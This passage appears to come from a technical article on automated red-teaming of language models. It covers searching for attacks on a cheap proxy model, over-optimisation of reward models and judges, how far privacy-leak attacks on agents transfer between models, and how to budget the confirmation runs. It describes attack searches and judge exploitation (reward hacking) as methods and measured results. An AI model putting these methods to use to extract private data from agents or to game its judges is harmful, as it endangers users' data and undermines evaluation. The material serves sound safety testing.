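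The first three rows assume that the error is independent of the final score. Under that assumption, a higher correlation changes how large N must be before the problem appears, but not which row applies. *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, therefore has several mathematical versions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) likewise finds that the outcome depends on both the error's tail and how the error is related to the goal.

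A judge's score between 0 and 1 can't strictly have heavy tails, but a score based on log-probabilities can. The last row seems more relevant to red-teaming, where a cautious final model refuses many candidates every time. The proxy's scores for those candidates may still range from 0 to 1, so the errors are largest where the final score is lowest.

A few misleading candidates can reverse the gains from a larger search. Suppose 1% of candidates exploit a weakness that both models share, and score 0.8 on the proxy and 0.5 on the final model. Another 0.1% exploit an error specific to the proxy, and score 1 on the proxy and 0 on the final model. All the others score 0 on both. If the search selects the candidate with the highest proxy score, that candidate's expected final score is 0.05 with 10 candidates, 0.29 with 100, 0.18 with 1,000 and 0.003 with 5,000. A pilot with 200 random candidates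 has an 82% chance of containing none of the misleading ones.

Such reversals were rare in the real data that Gui and colleagues examined. They tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing code. In three of those six, picking by score lowered correctness from the start, and by 8 to 17 points at N = 32. Overall ranking accuracy identified the risky combinations about as well as a statistic computed from the top of the ranking (an AUROC of 0.97 against 0.98), so an ordinary pilot still gives a useful warning. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the proxy's accuracy among the best responses determines the result. A red-teaming search with thousands of candidates goes much further into the top of the ranking than a search over 32 responses.

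### From Gao's formulas to later work

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation in language models. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its "gold" scores, and then optimised a language model's responses against the proxies.

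They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the *KL divergence* between the optimised model and the original. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For picking the best of n responses it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. The gold score followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

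R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the score peaks at 1.25 when n is about 1,400 and falls to 1.16 by n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000.

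They attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. Part of the gap between the proxy's gains and α comes from the selection effect derived above, which makes the gains smaller than they look but doesn't reverse them. They attribute β mostly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, for which its scores are unreliable. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did barely better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one.

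In a red-teaming search, the proxy model and judge together act as the reward model. The curves may well have a similar shape there, but a team would have to measure α and β for its own search.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods with no separate reward model, so over-optimisation doesn't require one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which best-of-n must eventually lower the true reward. But work by Gui and colleagues suggests that with many reward models, the true reward doesn't start to fall at the budgets people use.

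Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If the proxy learned from M comparisons and the KL divergence may not exceed K, the attainable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

The rule fitted well in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It implies that optimisation beyond a KL divergence of about log M is wasted or harmful, and that extra data helps slowly. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(log M) by only about 40%. A team that trains a small predictor on the final model's scores may therefore do better to stop the search earlier than to collect a much larger training set.

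### Attacks that partly overfit the search model

Zhang and Yang measured how much of a search's gain remains when the model changes. During the search, GPT-4.1-mini played both the defending agent, which holds private information, and the attacking agent, which tries to get it. The proposer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrote the attacker's instructions.

Their main score, *leak velocity*, measures how much leaks and how soon. A conversation scores 1 if the defender discloses every sensitive item in its first action, less if items come out later, and 0 if nothing leaks. An average of 76% can therefore mean that more than 76% of conversations leaked something. In their initial tests, the share of conversations with any leak was typically 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the leak velocity.

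Zhang and Yang chose five training scenarios in which the defender leaked very little at first. They searched for attacks, then for defence instructions that stopped those attacks, and then repeated both steps. A third search for attacks found nothing effective. At each step of an attack search, 30 sets of instructions got one conversation each, and the winner got ten more. Choosing the best of 30 on one conversation each invites the optimizer's curse, so after each search they ran every scenario another 20 times. They then replaced the defending model and kept the attacks the same:

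| Defending model | Before the search | First-round attacks | First-round attacks, improved defence | Second-round attacks, improved defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (used in the search) | 3.4% | 76.0% | 2.5% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 52.2% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 21.3% | 69.1% | 29.3% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.5% | 39.4% | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.0% | 43.9% | 5.1% | 9.4% |
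| GPT-oss-20b | 3.0% | 48.8% | 3.6% | 11.7% |

The first-round attacks transferred well, raising leak velocity by 73 points on the search model, 49 on GPT-4.1 and 38 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the second round, the gains were 40 points on the search model but only 7 on GPT-4.1 and 17 on Gemini. The search model's figures come from fresh conversations, so the smaller gains on the other models are unlikely to be sampling luck.

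Zhang and Yang conclude that the attacks partly overfit the search model but still transfer. Their best evidence comes from GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model that leaked more than GPT-4.1-mini before the search. If only robustness mattered, the attacks should have worked better on GPT-4.1-nano, but they worked less well in both rounds. Overfitting is harder to separate from robustness for GPT-4.1, because it leaked only about half as much as GPT-4.1-mini in a broader test with basic instructions.

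The 6.8% is also a poor estimate of how well GPT-4.1 resists attack, because the direct search started from the same improved defence and found serious weaknesses in GPT-4.1. A team that relied on the transferred attacks would have concluded that the defence nearly solved the problem.

The attacks also worked in 100 other scenarios after Gemini 2.5 Pro adapted them. The first-round attacks raised leak velocity there from 31.2% to 49.4%. Against the improved defence, the second-round attacks reached 17.6%, compared with 6.5% for the first-round ones. In a small trial with a live email account, one attack worked on GPT-5.1 in three of five attempts.

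Zhang and Yang then tested whether a cheaper model could find good defences. They repeated the second round with GPT-4.1-nano, which costs a quarter as much as GPT-4.1-mini, as either the attacker or the defender. They tested the resulting defences on GPT-4.1-mini against the original second-round attacks, which had reached 42.2%. The defence from the search with the cheaper attacker lowered this to 20.7%, and the one from the search with the cheaper defender lowered it to 23.3%. The original second-round defence lowered it to 7.1%, but the search that produced it had used these same attacks. A repeat search with GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, which had not used them, produced a defence that lowered it to 6.6%. The weaker protection therefore seems to come from the cheaper model, although each arrangement was searched only once, so luck may have played some part.

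### Choosing the peak of 6,000 noisy scores

Image classifiers offer a similar case. Altering the training images, such as by cropping or recolouring them, can make a classifier more accurate, but testing each set of alterations properly requires a full training run. Researchers therefore often train for one *epoch*, a single pass through the data, and use the resulting accuracy as the proxy score. In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) checked this proxy by retraining with the best sets of alterations for 20 epochs.

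The rank correlation between one-epoch and 20-epoch accuracies was 0.76 on one dataset but close to zero on two others with the same type of network. Range restriction is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a control comparison over the same range of scores still gave 0.82.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the best of 6,000 randomly assembled candidates had the highest accuracy of any method after one epoch, at 61%. The random method's best result after 20 epochs was 81%. A language model that wrote only ten candidates had a best accuracy of 47% after one epoch but 87% after 20. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the best of thousands of noisy scores will usually belong to a candidate that the proxy overrates, and that this is less likely with the best of ten.

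The argument is sound, but the comparison doesn't test it in isolation, because the language model may have written better candidates. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run the obvious control of retraining a random subset of the 6,000. A correlation near zero would also cause a milder problem than over-optimisation. With r = 0, the winner is on average no better or worse than a random candidate. So the results are stronger evidence that a proxy can be useless without anyone noticing than that a long search did harm.

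One CIFAR-10 result is encouraging for people who use cheaper models. Swapping the network for a different one while keeping the training length the same preserved the ranking well, with a correlation of about 0.85 after both one epoch and 20. Cutting the training short caused the problem. The analogous mistake in red-teaming would be to shorten a 30-turn conversation to three turns to save money, which may distort the ranking more than using a smaller model does.

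### Errors that belong to the judge

A high proxy score can be wrong because the final model behaves differently from the proxy, or because the judge is mistaken about what it reads. Write S(x) for the proxy score, R(x) for the final score and T(x) for the rate at which a careful person would find the behaviour in the final model's responses. Then

S(x) − T(x) = [S(x) − R(x)] + [R(x) − T(x)].

The first bracket is the proxy model's error and the second is the judge's error. A confirmation run with the same judge measures R(x), so it can reveal only the proxy's error.

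Suppose the search for flattery produces a message asking for a glowing advertisement for the umbrella shop. The proxy model writes one, and the judge mistakenly gives it a score of 1 because it contains unreserved praise. The final model also writes one, since this is an ordinary request, and gets the same score. The confirmation run then matches the search result, even though neither response is flattery.

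In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) describes a working system that looked for defects. A revised prompt raised the share of its explanations that a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new explanations used vocabulary that the judge tended to accept, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested both general models and models trained as judges, and reports that minimal answers containing no solution often receive a positive verdict. Transluce also found that its search could game existing judges.

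A rare mistake matters if the search produces enough chances to make it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicts which of a judge's mistakes a model will learn to exploit from how often the model produces the relevant kind of answer and how often the judge accepts it. The expected number of false successes is

number of responses × share with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts.

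In the earlier cost example, the search takes 25,000 samples from the proxy. If 1% of the responses have a certain flaw and the judge accepts 10% of those, the search gets 25 false successes to build on. An evolutionary search or reinforcement learning can then make the flaw much more common.

The design of the judge affects how often this happens. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes early experiments that rewarded a proposer using a single automatic detector for a single goal. The attacks were less complex, and the proposer exploited the detector more often. With detailed instructions and a varied set of judging rubrics, the researchers found no significant exploitation. The trained proposer also did better than it had before training on unfamiliar goals, as measured by detectors not used in training, which is good evidence that it had learned more than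 how to exploit its judge.

A team can test the judge separately from the models. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) look for failures in both a language model and the reward model used to train it. For each harmful request, they also write a harmful response and a safe one, then check how the reward model scores them. This exposes a faulty reward model even when the language model refuses the request. They repair the reward model first, because otherwise its mistakes would carry over into the retrained language model. A red team can test its judge in the same way by mixing responses of known quality into those the judge scores.

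### Telling the two kinds of error apart

The scores alone rarely show what has gone wrong, but a few comparisons narrow it down:

| What the team observes | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|
| Proxy scores rise from round to round, but the same candidates' final scores don't | Proxy model |
| Candidates work on one proxy but not on another from a different developer | Proxy model |
| Fresh proxy samples score much lower than the samples used for selection | Sampling luck |
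| The final score is high, but a second judge or a human reader finds no misbehaviour | Judge |
| High-scoring responses share a format, length or phrase that has nothing to do with the behaviour | Judge |
| Scores jump after a trivial change in wording | Either; someone should read the responses |

A search can have several of these problems at once. Checking the judge first is best, because a faulty judge makes every other comparison in the table harder to interpret.

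### Remedies

Periodic checks on the final model are the most direct remedy for the proxy's errors. Every few rounds, the team runs some of the current best candidates on the final model and compares the gain with what the pilot predicted. Small checks are noisy. If final scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 30 candidates has a standard error of about 0.05, so a drop of that size could easily be chance. If the team uses these results to choose candidates or decide when to stop, it still needs fresh samples for the confirmation run.

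The checks also provide new training data if the proxy is a learned predictor. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a newly trained reward model in each, would raise the gold score by βd log k. They assumed, without testing it, that α and β stay the same from round to round. The extra data reduces over-optimisation but not the ordinary selection effect.

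The checks also make **early stopping** possible. Gui and colleagues prove that if the final score rises to a single peak, it is best to stop at the first point where another candidate brings no gain. They also chose a limit on N using half of their data and tested it on the other half. On the six risky combinations, the limit raised correctness by 9 points over always using 32 responses, but across all 65 combinations the gain was less than 1 point. Stopping early therefore helps mainly when the proxy is bad, which a team can normally learn only by checking.

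Using several dissimilar proxies makes it harder for a candidate to score well just by exploiting a quirk of one model. Suppose two proxies each have a correlation of 0.7 with the final score. Averaging their scores raises that correlation to only 0.72 if the proxies have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, but to 0.81 if they have a correlation of 0.5. Using the lower of the two scores is stricter, because a candidate that works on only one proxy gets no credit. However, the search will then also miss weaknesses that the final model shares with just one proxy.

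**Limits on drift** keep the search near candidates for which the proxy is known to work. The usual method in reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the trained proposer and the original. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors have heavy tails, because a model can then get an enormous proxy reward from very rare outputs, with hardly any KL divergence and no real improvement. The two reward models they examined appeared to have light tails. In that case the penalty does work if the errors are also independent of true quality, but they doubt that this independence holds in practice.

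Small drift can do damage in practice too. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on a small test set fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a typical limit would not have stopped the training. Wahi points out that in searches that rewrite prompts, a limit on the number of edited words doesn't limit the change in behaviour, since one short instruction can change a model's responses completely.

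Another approach is to lower the scores of unfamiliar responses, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does for best-of-n. In red-teaming this conflicts with the purpose of the search, because an unfamiliar candidate may be a new kind of failure. Sending some unfamiliar candidates to the final model makes more sense than discarding them.

**A second judge** can catch errors that remain after all of these remedies. It should be a different model, or preferably a different kind of test, and it should stay out of the search. If the search optimises against both judges, it can produce results that satisfy both, and neither then gives independent evidence. Two language models may also make the same mistake, so someone should read a random sample of the successes. If a reader finds no false successes among 30, the true share of false successes could still be as high as about 10%.

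## Dividing the budget between the cheaper and the stronger model

Most remedies for over-optimisation need responses from the final model, so a team has to decide how many to buy and when. In the earlier example, which had 5,000 candidates, each sample cost $0.01 on the proxy and $0.20 on the final model. The team spent $250 on the search and $400 on testing the best 100 candidates. It can get more out of the same $650 by dividing it differently.

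### Searching on the proxy and confirming at the end

The simplest schedule has three steps:

1. Score every candidate on the proxy.
2. Send the k candidates with the highest proxy scores to the final model.
3. Report how those k candidates score there.

This suits a final model that is available only briefly, such as in the last days before a release. The drawback is that the team cannot use what it learns from the final model to redirect the search.

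The main decision is how large to make k. The table gives the expected final score of the best candidate on the shortlist, in standard deviations above the average of all 5,000. The values are calculated on the assumption that the two scores are jointly normal and that the final model ranks the shortlist exactly.

| Candidates sent to the final model | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
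|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 2.58 | 3.31 |
| 10 | 2.42 | 3.35 | 3.63 |
| 100 | 3.13 | 3.62 | 3.68 |
| 500 | 3.45 | 3.67 | 3.68 |
| All 5,000 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.68 |

If candidates make the final model misbehave 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a score of 3.62 means a failure rate of about 56%.

The weaker the correlation between the two models' scores, the longer the shortlist to test on the stronger model needs to be. At a correlation of 0.9, ten candidates are nearly enough. At 0.7, going from 10 to 100 candidates adds 2.7 points to the best failure rate, but going from 100 to 500 adds only half a point and costs another $1,600 at twenty samples per candidate. The cheaper model is still useful at 0.3, where a shortlist of 100 does as well as testing nearly 700 random candidates.

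Twenty samples per candidate can't rank a shortlist exactly, because their standard error is about 11 points and the spread between candidates is only 10. If the correlation is 0.7 and the team picks whichever candidate fails most often in its twenty samples, the expected score of that pick is about 2.8 with a shortlist of 10 or 100, and 2.6 with 500. The longest list does worst because more candidates have a chance to fail often by chance, and because the team isn't using the proxy's ranking to make the pick. Combining the proxy's score with the sampled failure rate would be better, as would taking more samples of the candidates that look promising.

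### Successive halving

Successive halving does the latter. *Think More or Read More?* (2026), a study of how to divide a token budget, gives a version that works as follows when the options are red-teaming candidates:

1. Divide the final-model budget equally between the planned rounds.
2. Give every remaining candidate the same number of new samples, as many as the round's budget allows.
3. Average all the samples each candidate has had so far.
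4. Keep the better half, and double the number of new samples per candidate for the next round.
5. Stop when few enough candidates remain or the money runs out.

Every round costs the same, because half as many candidates get twice as many samples. Applied to the shortlist of 100, the method fits the original budget:

| Step | Candidates | New samples per candidate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search on the proxy | 5,000 | 5 | $250 |
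| Round 1 on the final model | 100 | 5 | $100 |
| Round 2 on the final model | 50 | 10 | $100 |
| Round 3 on the final model | 25 | 20 | $100 |
| Confirmation run | 5 | 100 | $100 |

The five finalists now have a standard error of at most 5 points each, but the team learns little about the 50 candidates it drops after five samples, and some of those will be good. A candidate that elicits a failure half the time has a 19% chance of eliciting at most one in five samples, and would then probably be dropped in round 1.

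Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, used the same idea to design a judge. They compared 4,480 configurations that differed in the model, the prompt, the temperature and the way the judge states its verdict. They tested all of them on 400 instructions that people had already judged, then the best 1,200 on 1,200 instructions, and finally the best 400 on 3,548. They chose the best configurations based on both agreement with people and price.

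Salinas and colleagues estimate that dropping some configurations before testing them in full reduced the cost of the search to a third of what testing every configuration in full would have cost. They warn that dropping configurations faster would save more but risk losing good ones. The factor of 1,000 in the paper's title comes mostly from a cheaper way of measuring a judge's quality. On 3,000 new instructions, the best large judge agreed with people 49% of the time, compared with 50% for an established judge that cost two and a half times as much to run.

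Their early rounds used a smaller sample of the same human judgements, so a good configuration could fail only by chance. When the first round runs on a proxy model, a good candidate can also fail because the two models differ, and more proxy samples won't correct that. It therefore makes sense to eliminate a smaller share of candidates on the proxy than on the final model.

### Choosing the model at every step

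Multi-fidelity search has no fixed stages. It decides at each step which candidate to sample next and on which model. Lu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Bias*, describe a common rule of this kind and propose an extension. Both calculate two upper limits on each candidate's final score:

limit from the proxy = average proxy score + sampling error + largest possible gap between the models

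limit from the final model = average final score + sampling error

The search then repeats four steps:

1. Take the lower of the two limits for each candidate.
2. Choose the candidate for which this number is highest.
3. Sample it on the proxy if its proxy score is still too noisy, and otherwise on the final model.
4. Update the averages and limits.

Suppose a candidate has an average proxy score of 0.30, with a sampling error of 0.05 and a possible gap of 0.20 between its proxy and final scores. Its final score can't exceed 0.55, so once another candidate has a confirmed score of 0.60, the search can ignore this one. If the gap could be 0.50, the limit is 0.85 and the candidate needs testing on the final model.

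The extension is for proxies that improve with use. It keeps sampling the proxy a little longer if this should narrow the gap enough to avoid an expensive test. That could help with a predictor that learns from each result, but an ordinary proxy model doesn't improve with more sampling.

Lu and colleagues tested both rules on choosing among four prompts for a text-classification task. The cheap source was a weak judge, and the expensive source, checking against the correct answers, cost 500 times as much. They measured each method's *regret*, the shortfall from always using the best prompt, weighted by cost. Over 200 runs, average regret was 4,023 for the extended rule, 5,359 for the common rule and 5,083 for a method that used only the expensive source. Standard errors were nearly 300, so the common rule was no better than ignoring the weak judge.

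The conditions were also favourable, because the judge's errors followed a formula the researchers chose and the algorithms received a valid limit on the gap. A red team rarely has such a limit. For Transluce's prompts, the gap between GPT-oss-20b and Claude Opus 4.1 was 0.9. But to rule a candidate out, a red team only needs a limit on how far the final score can exceed the proxy score. That limit may be much smaller when the proxy is the easier model to break, and the pilot can give a rough estimate of it.

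The algorithm also starts by sampling every candidate once on each model. This would cost $1,050 for 5,000 candidates, so a red team would have to make a shortlist first.

Chemists and materials scientists use multi-fidelity search to divide work between rough simulations and real experiments, training a predictor on both. Lee, Errington and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, compared 15 predictors on nine tasks. In one experiment, they separately varied the overall correlation between the cheap and expensive sources and the overlap between their top ten candidates. The advantage of neural networks over a standard Gaussian process depended strongly on the overlap and hardly at all on the correlation. They also found that testing the candidate with the highest predicted score was more reliable than exploring where the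 predictor was uncertain. In one task, exploring raised a network's final shortfall from 0.88 to 6.13.

A red team faces the same kind of choice when it picks the proposer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) considers a team that can buy, say, 50,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku or, at ten times the price per prompt, 5,000 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team takes a small sample from each model and forecasts which full set will contain the most effective prompt.

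### Checks that recalibrate the proxy

A team can also check the final model during the search and use the results to correct the proxy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, built a system that does this for engineering problems such as fast battery charging, where each real test is a slow simulation. It works roughly like this:

1. A language model writes new designs, and a group of small proxy programs scores them.
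2. At regular intervals, the real simulation tests a design with a high predicted score, an uncertain one or an unusual one. Now and then it tests a new design that no proxy has ranked.
3. After each batch of real results, the system refits the proxy programs and rescores the waiting designs. A language model also writes new proxy programs from time to time.
4. Only designs that have passed a real test can serve as the basis for later ones.

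To show why a fixed proxy isn't enough, Liu and colleagues searched for brighter fluorescent proteins using a proxy they never updated. The proxy's predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

Across five engineering tasks, Janus needed on average 59% fewer real tests than a search that tested every design to reach 99% of that search's improvement. The reduction ranged from 17% to 83%, with only three runs per method on each task. Turning off the evolution of new proxy programs reduced the final improvement by 13% on one task and 34% on another. A Gaussian process proxy based on the similarity of the designs' code did worse than no proxy on four of the five tasks.

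In a red-teaming search, correcting the proxy scores helps only if it improves the ranking of candidates. If the checks show that final scores are about half the proxy scores, halving every proxy score makes the forecasts more accurate but leaves the candidates in the same order, so the search carries on as before. To improve the ranking, the correction has to treat candidates differently, for example by lowering the scores of one type of scenario or giving more weight to one of several proxies. Transluce's mixed reward instead includes stronger models' responses directly in the score.

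Five checks of 20 candidates, with five samples per candidate, would cost $100 of the $400 in the example. For a search of this size, a sensible default is probably to search with the cheaper model, run a few such checks along the way, and finish with successive halving. Multi-fidelity search requires a bound on the gap between the two models' rewards, which few teams have, and refitting a predictor is worthwhile only if there are enough results from the stronger model to learn from.

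### A direct comparison on ordinary tasks

*Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a search on a cheap model can replace one on the model that will be deployed. It optimised ordinary task prompts, such as instructions for answering questions, so the results bear only indirectly on red-teaming, but the search has the same structure as a red-teaming search. A strong proposer reads transcripts and revises a prompt, a cheap proxy model answers test questions with it, and a stronger final model then uses the finished prompt unchanged.

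The study covered four tasks (answering questions from several documents, following instructions, competition mathematics and finding evidence for claims) and eleven models. For comparison, Oved and colleagues ran the whole search on the final model, which was also the proposer. Both searches used the same data and the same number of evaluations, and each result is an average over three runs.

The cheap search matched or beat the expensive one in 36 of 48 comparisons, and its worst result was 6.1% below the expensive search's. It cost 5.6 to 14 times less with Claude and GPT final models and 25 to 54 times less with Gemini, whose larger models write long chains of reasoning for every answer. With a small open model running on a shared internal server, outside models cost at most about $2 per run, not counting the server.

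Two things changed at once in these comparisons, since the cheap search also had a stronger proposer. For one task, instruction-following, Oved and colleagues separated the two effects. The final model was Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Model answering during the search | Proposer | Final score | Cost of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.5% | $1.95 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.6% | $3.11 |
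| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | $22.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 56.0% | $28.52 |

With the same strong proposer, searching on the cheap model cost about a ninth as much and lowered the score by 1.4 points, which is the fairest estimate of the quality lost by using the proxy. The choice of proposer mattered much more. The weak proposer's prompt scored about as well on the cheap model but 15 points worse on Haiku, so the drop was not visible in the scores during the search.

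Those scores also made the cheap search look worse than it was. In 29 of 32 pairings, it ended with a lower score than the expensive search on its own test questions, by a median of 7.8 points. The prompts from both searches then did about equally well on the final model, so a low proxy score may only mean that the proxy is weak.

Oved and colleagues identify two conditions in which cheap search doesn't help. If the cheap model scores close to zero with every prompt, the reward is too sparse to guide the search. If the final model is already near its limit, no search can improve it much. On instruction-following, for example, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 73.1% with the original prompt, 71.2% with the prompt from the expensive search and 69.7% with the one from the cheap search.

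Red-teaming may benefit less. A clear instruction should help a strong model at least as much as a weak one, but an attack that works on a weak model may fail on a stronger one, because developers train their newest models to resist attacks. The savings would also be smaller, because answering used more than 96% of the tokens in these searches, while in Petri the proposer typically uses the most.

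### What a biased proxy can and can't spoil

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, give a rule for using a proxy without having to trust it. Proxy scores may decide what to try next, but every conclusion must rest on real evaluations. They prove that if the conclusions come from valid intervals around real results, no error in the proxy can make those conclusions less reliable. A bad proxy can still waste the budget on testing poor candidates. If predictions count as measurements, a search can confirm the wrong candidate without running any real evaluations.

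Ma and Zhao tried this on three design problems with 17,353 options in total, and they knew the true score of every option. On one problem, a search guided by a good proxy needed 94 real evaluations to reach a target quality, while random search needed 204. A search guided by a deliberately biased proxy did worse than random search for most of the budget, but its reported results were still correct because real evaluations supported them. When Ma and Zhao simply trusted the biased proxy, it predicted a score of 0.43 for a design that actually scored 0.34.

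They also propose an *audit* of the proxy that imitates the search. The tester draws a group of candidates, evaluates the one the proxy scores highest with the stronger model, and repeats this with new groups. The audit can find errors that an ordinary accuracy test misses. Two proxies of the same type each overrated about 25% of random candidates by more than the allowed margin. But in groups of 1,000 candidates, one proxy never gave its highest score to an overrated candidate, while the other always did.

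A red team can run this audit on the 5,000 candidates it has already scored. It divides them at random into 50 groups of 100 and samples the final model five times on each group's winner, which costs $50. With a correlation of 0.7, the winners should make the final model misbehave about 38% of the time on average, compared with 20% for random candidates. The standard error is about 3 points, so a useless proxy would be obvious. Ma and Zhao recommend a new audit whenever the proxy or the source of candidates changes, which happens constantly in an adaptive search.

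A proxy saved the most real evaluations when the goal was to find options that were good enough. On a problem of choosing neural-network designs, a proxy that had passed its audit found designs in the top 1% with 25 times fewer real evaluations than random sampling. When the evaluations used to audit and train the proxy were included, the factor fell to 14 for a project that needed 100 designs and 6 for one that needed 25. A better search method without a proxy might narrow this gap. Ma and Zhao show that a proxy can't reduce the number of real evaluations needed to prove which option on a fixed list is best if the options have no known structure in common, because each option needs its own real evidence.

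### The confirmation run

Because of the optimizer's curse, a team can't fairly estimate a candidate's failure rate from the same samples it used to pick that candidate. If 25 finalists all have a true failure rate of 30% and each is sampled twenty times, the highest observed rate will be about 50% by luck alone.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this effect in systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the winner's measured advantage was compared with its advantage on held-out questions. The held-out advantage was smaller by about as much as sampling noise predicts, across nine settings and tests of 8 to 256 questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to leaderboards, where the top model's score is partly luck.

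A confirmation run avoids the problem if the team first decides everything that could affect the result. This includes the list of candidates, the number of samples, the judge and its rubric, the system prompt, the temperature, how to treat error messages and the rate that counts as a success. The team then reports every candidate on the list, including those that no longer work. If it changes the rubric after seeing the results, it needs new samples.

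The number of repeats needed depends on the threshold for confirmation. Suppose a candidate is confirmed if it works in at least half of its samples. With 20 samples, a candidate with a true success rate of 30% passes this test about 5% of the time, so a list of 100 such candidates would produce about five false confirmations. With 100 samples each, there would almost certainly be none. Testing 100 candidates that thoroughly would cost $2,000, which is another reason to narrow the list first.

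Some random candidates are also worth including as a control, which Shrestha and colleagues lacked in their study of image classifiers. Sampling twenty random candidates twenty times each costs $80 and shows how much the search improved on the proposer's ordinary output. Finally, the team shouldn't keep sampling until a candidate crosses the threshold, unless it uses a statistical method that allows for this.

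### Using proxy scores to sharpen an average

Sometimes a team wants to estimate how often the final model misbehaves across a fixed set of scenarios, rather than find the worst one. Proxy scores can make this estimate more precise even if they are biased.

Suppose the set contains 5,000 scenarios, and the team has proxy scores for all of them. It draws 200 at random and runs those on the final model. The adjusted estimate is

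final average in the sample − b × (proxy average in the sample − proxy average in the whole set),

where b is the slope of the line that best predicts final scores from proxy scores. For example, the final model might misbehave in 12% of the sampled scenarios. The proxy misbehaves in 34% of the sample but only 30% of the whole set, so the sample happened to contain slightly too many difficult scenarios. With b = 0.5, the adjusted estimate is 12 − 0.5 × 4, or 10%. The proxy's general tendency to misbehave more often cancels out, because the formula uses only the difference between its two averages.

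If proxy scores are plentiful, the adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the proxy and final-model scores as measured, sampling noise included. A correlation of 0.7 reduces the variance to 51% of its original value, which makes 200 final-model results as informative as about 390 without the proxy. A correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 19%, but 0.3 only to 91%. The 200 scenarios must be a random sample, because candidates that a search selected for their high scores don't represent the whole set.

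*CELEUS* (2026) extends this idea to a test that a team can stop at any time. It starts with proxy scores for the whole set and draws one item at a time, favouring items where it expects the proxy to be wrong. At each step it computes

(scores of items already evaluated + proxy scores of the rest)/N + (true score − proxy score of the new item)/(Nq),

where N is the number of items in the set and q is the probability with which the method drew the new item. Dividing by q compensates for the uneven sampling, so the expected value of each estimate is the true average of the set.

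The method turns these estimates into an interval by, in effect, placing a series of bets against every possible value of the average. Bets against the correct value make no profit on average, so the winnings from them are unlikely ever to become large. The method rules out a value once the winnings against it reach a fixed limit, and the remaining values form the interval. A 95% interval built this way has at least a 95% chance of containing the true average at every step, so a team can check it after each result and stop when it is narrow enough. An earlier method without this guarantee missed the true value in 16% of simulated tests instead of the intended 5%.

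On three sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, *CELEUS* needed 54% to 62% fewer evaluated items than a standard method to produce an interval 5 points wide. The proxies were models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the models under test were several times larger. A version that used plain random sampling and no proxy needed 37% to 46% fewer items than the standard method, so only part of the reduction came from the proxies. The full method needed 18% to 37% fewer items than that version.

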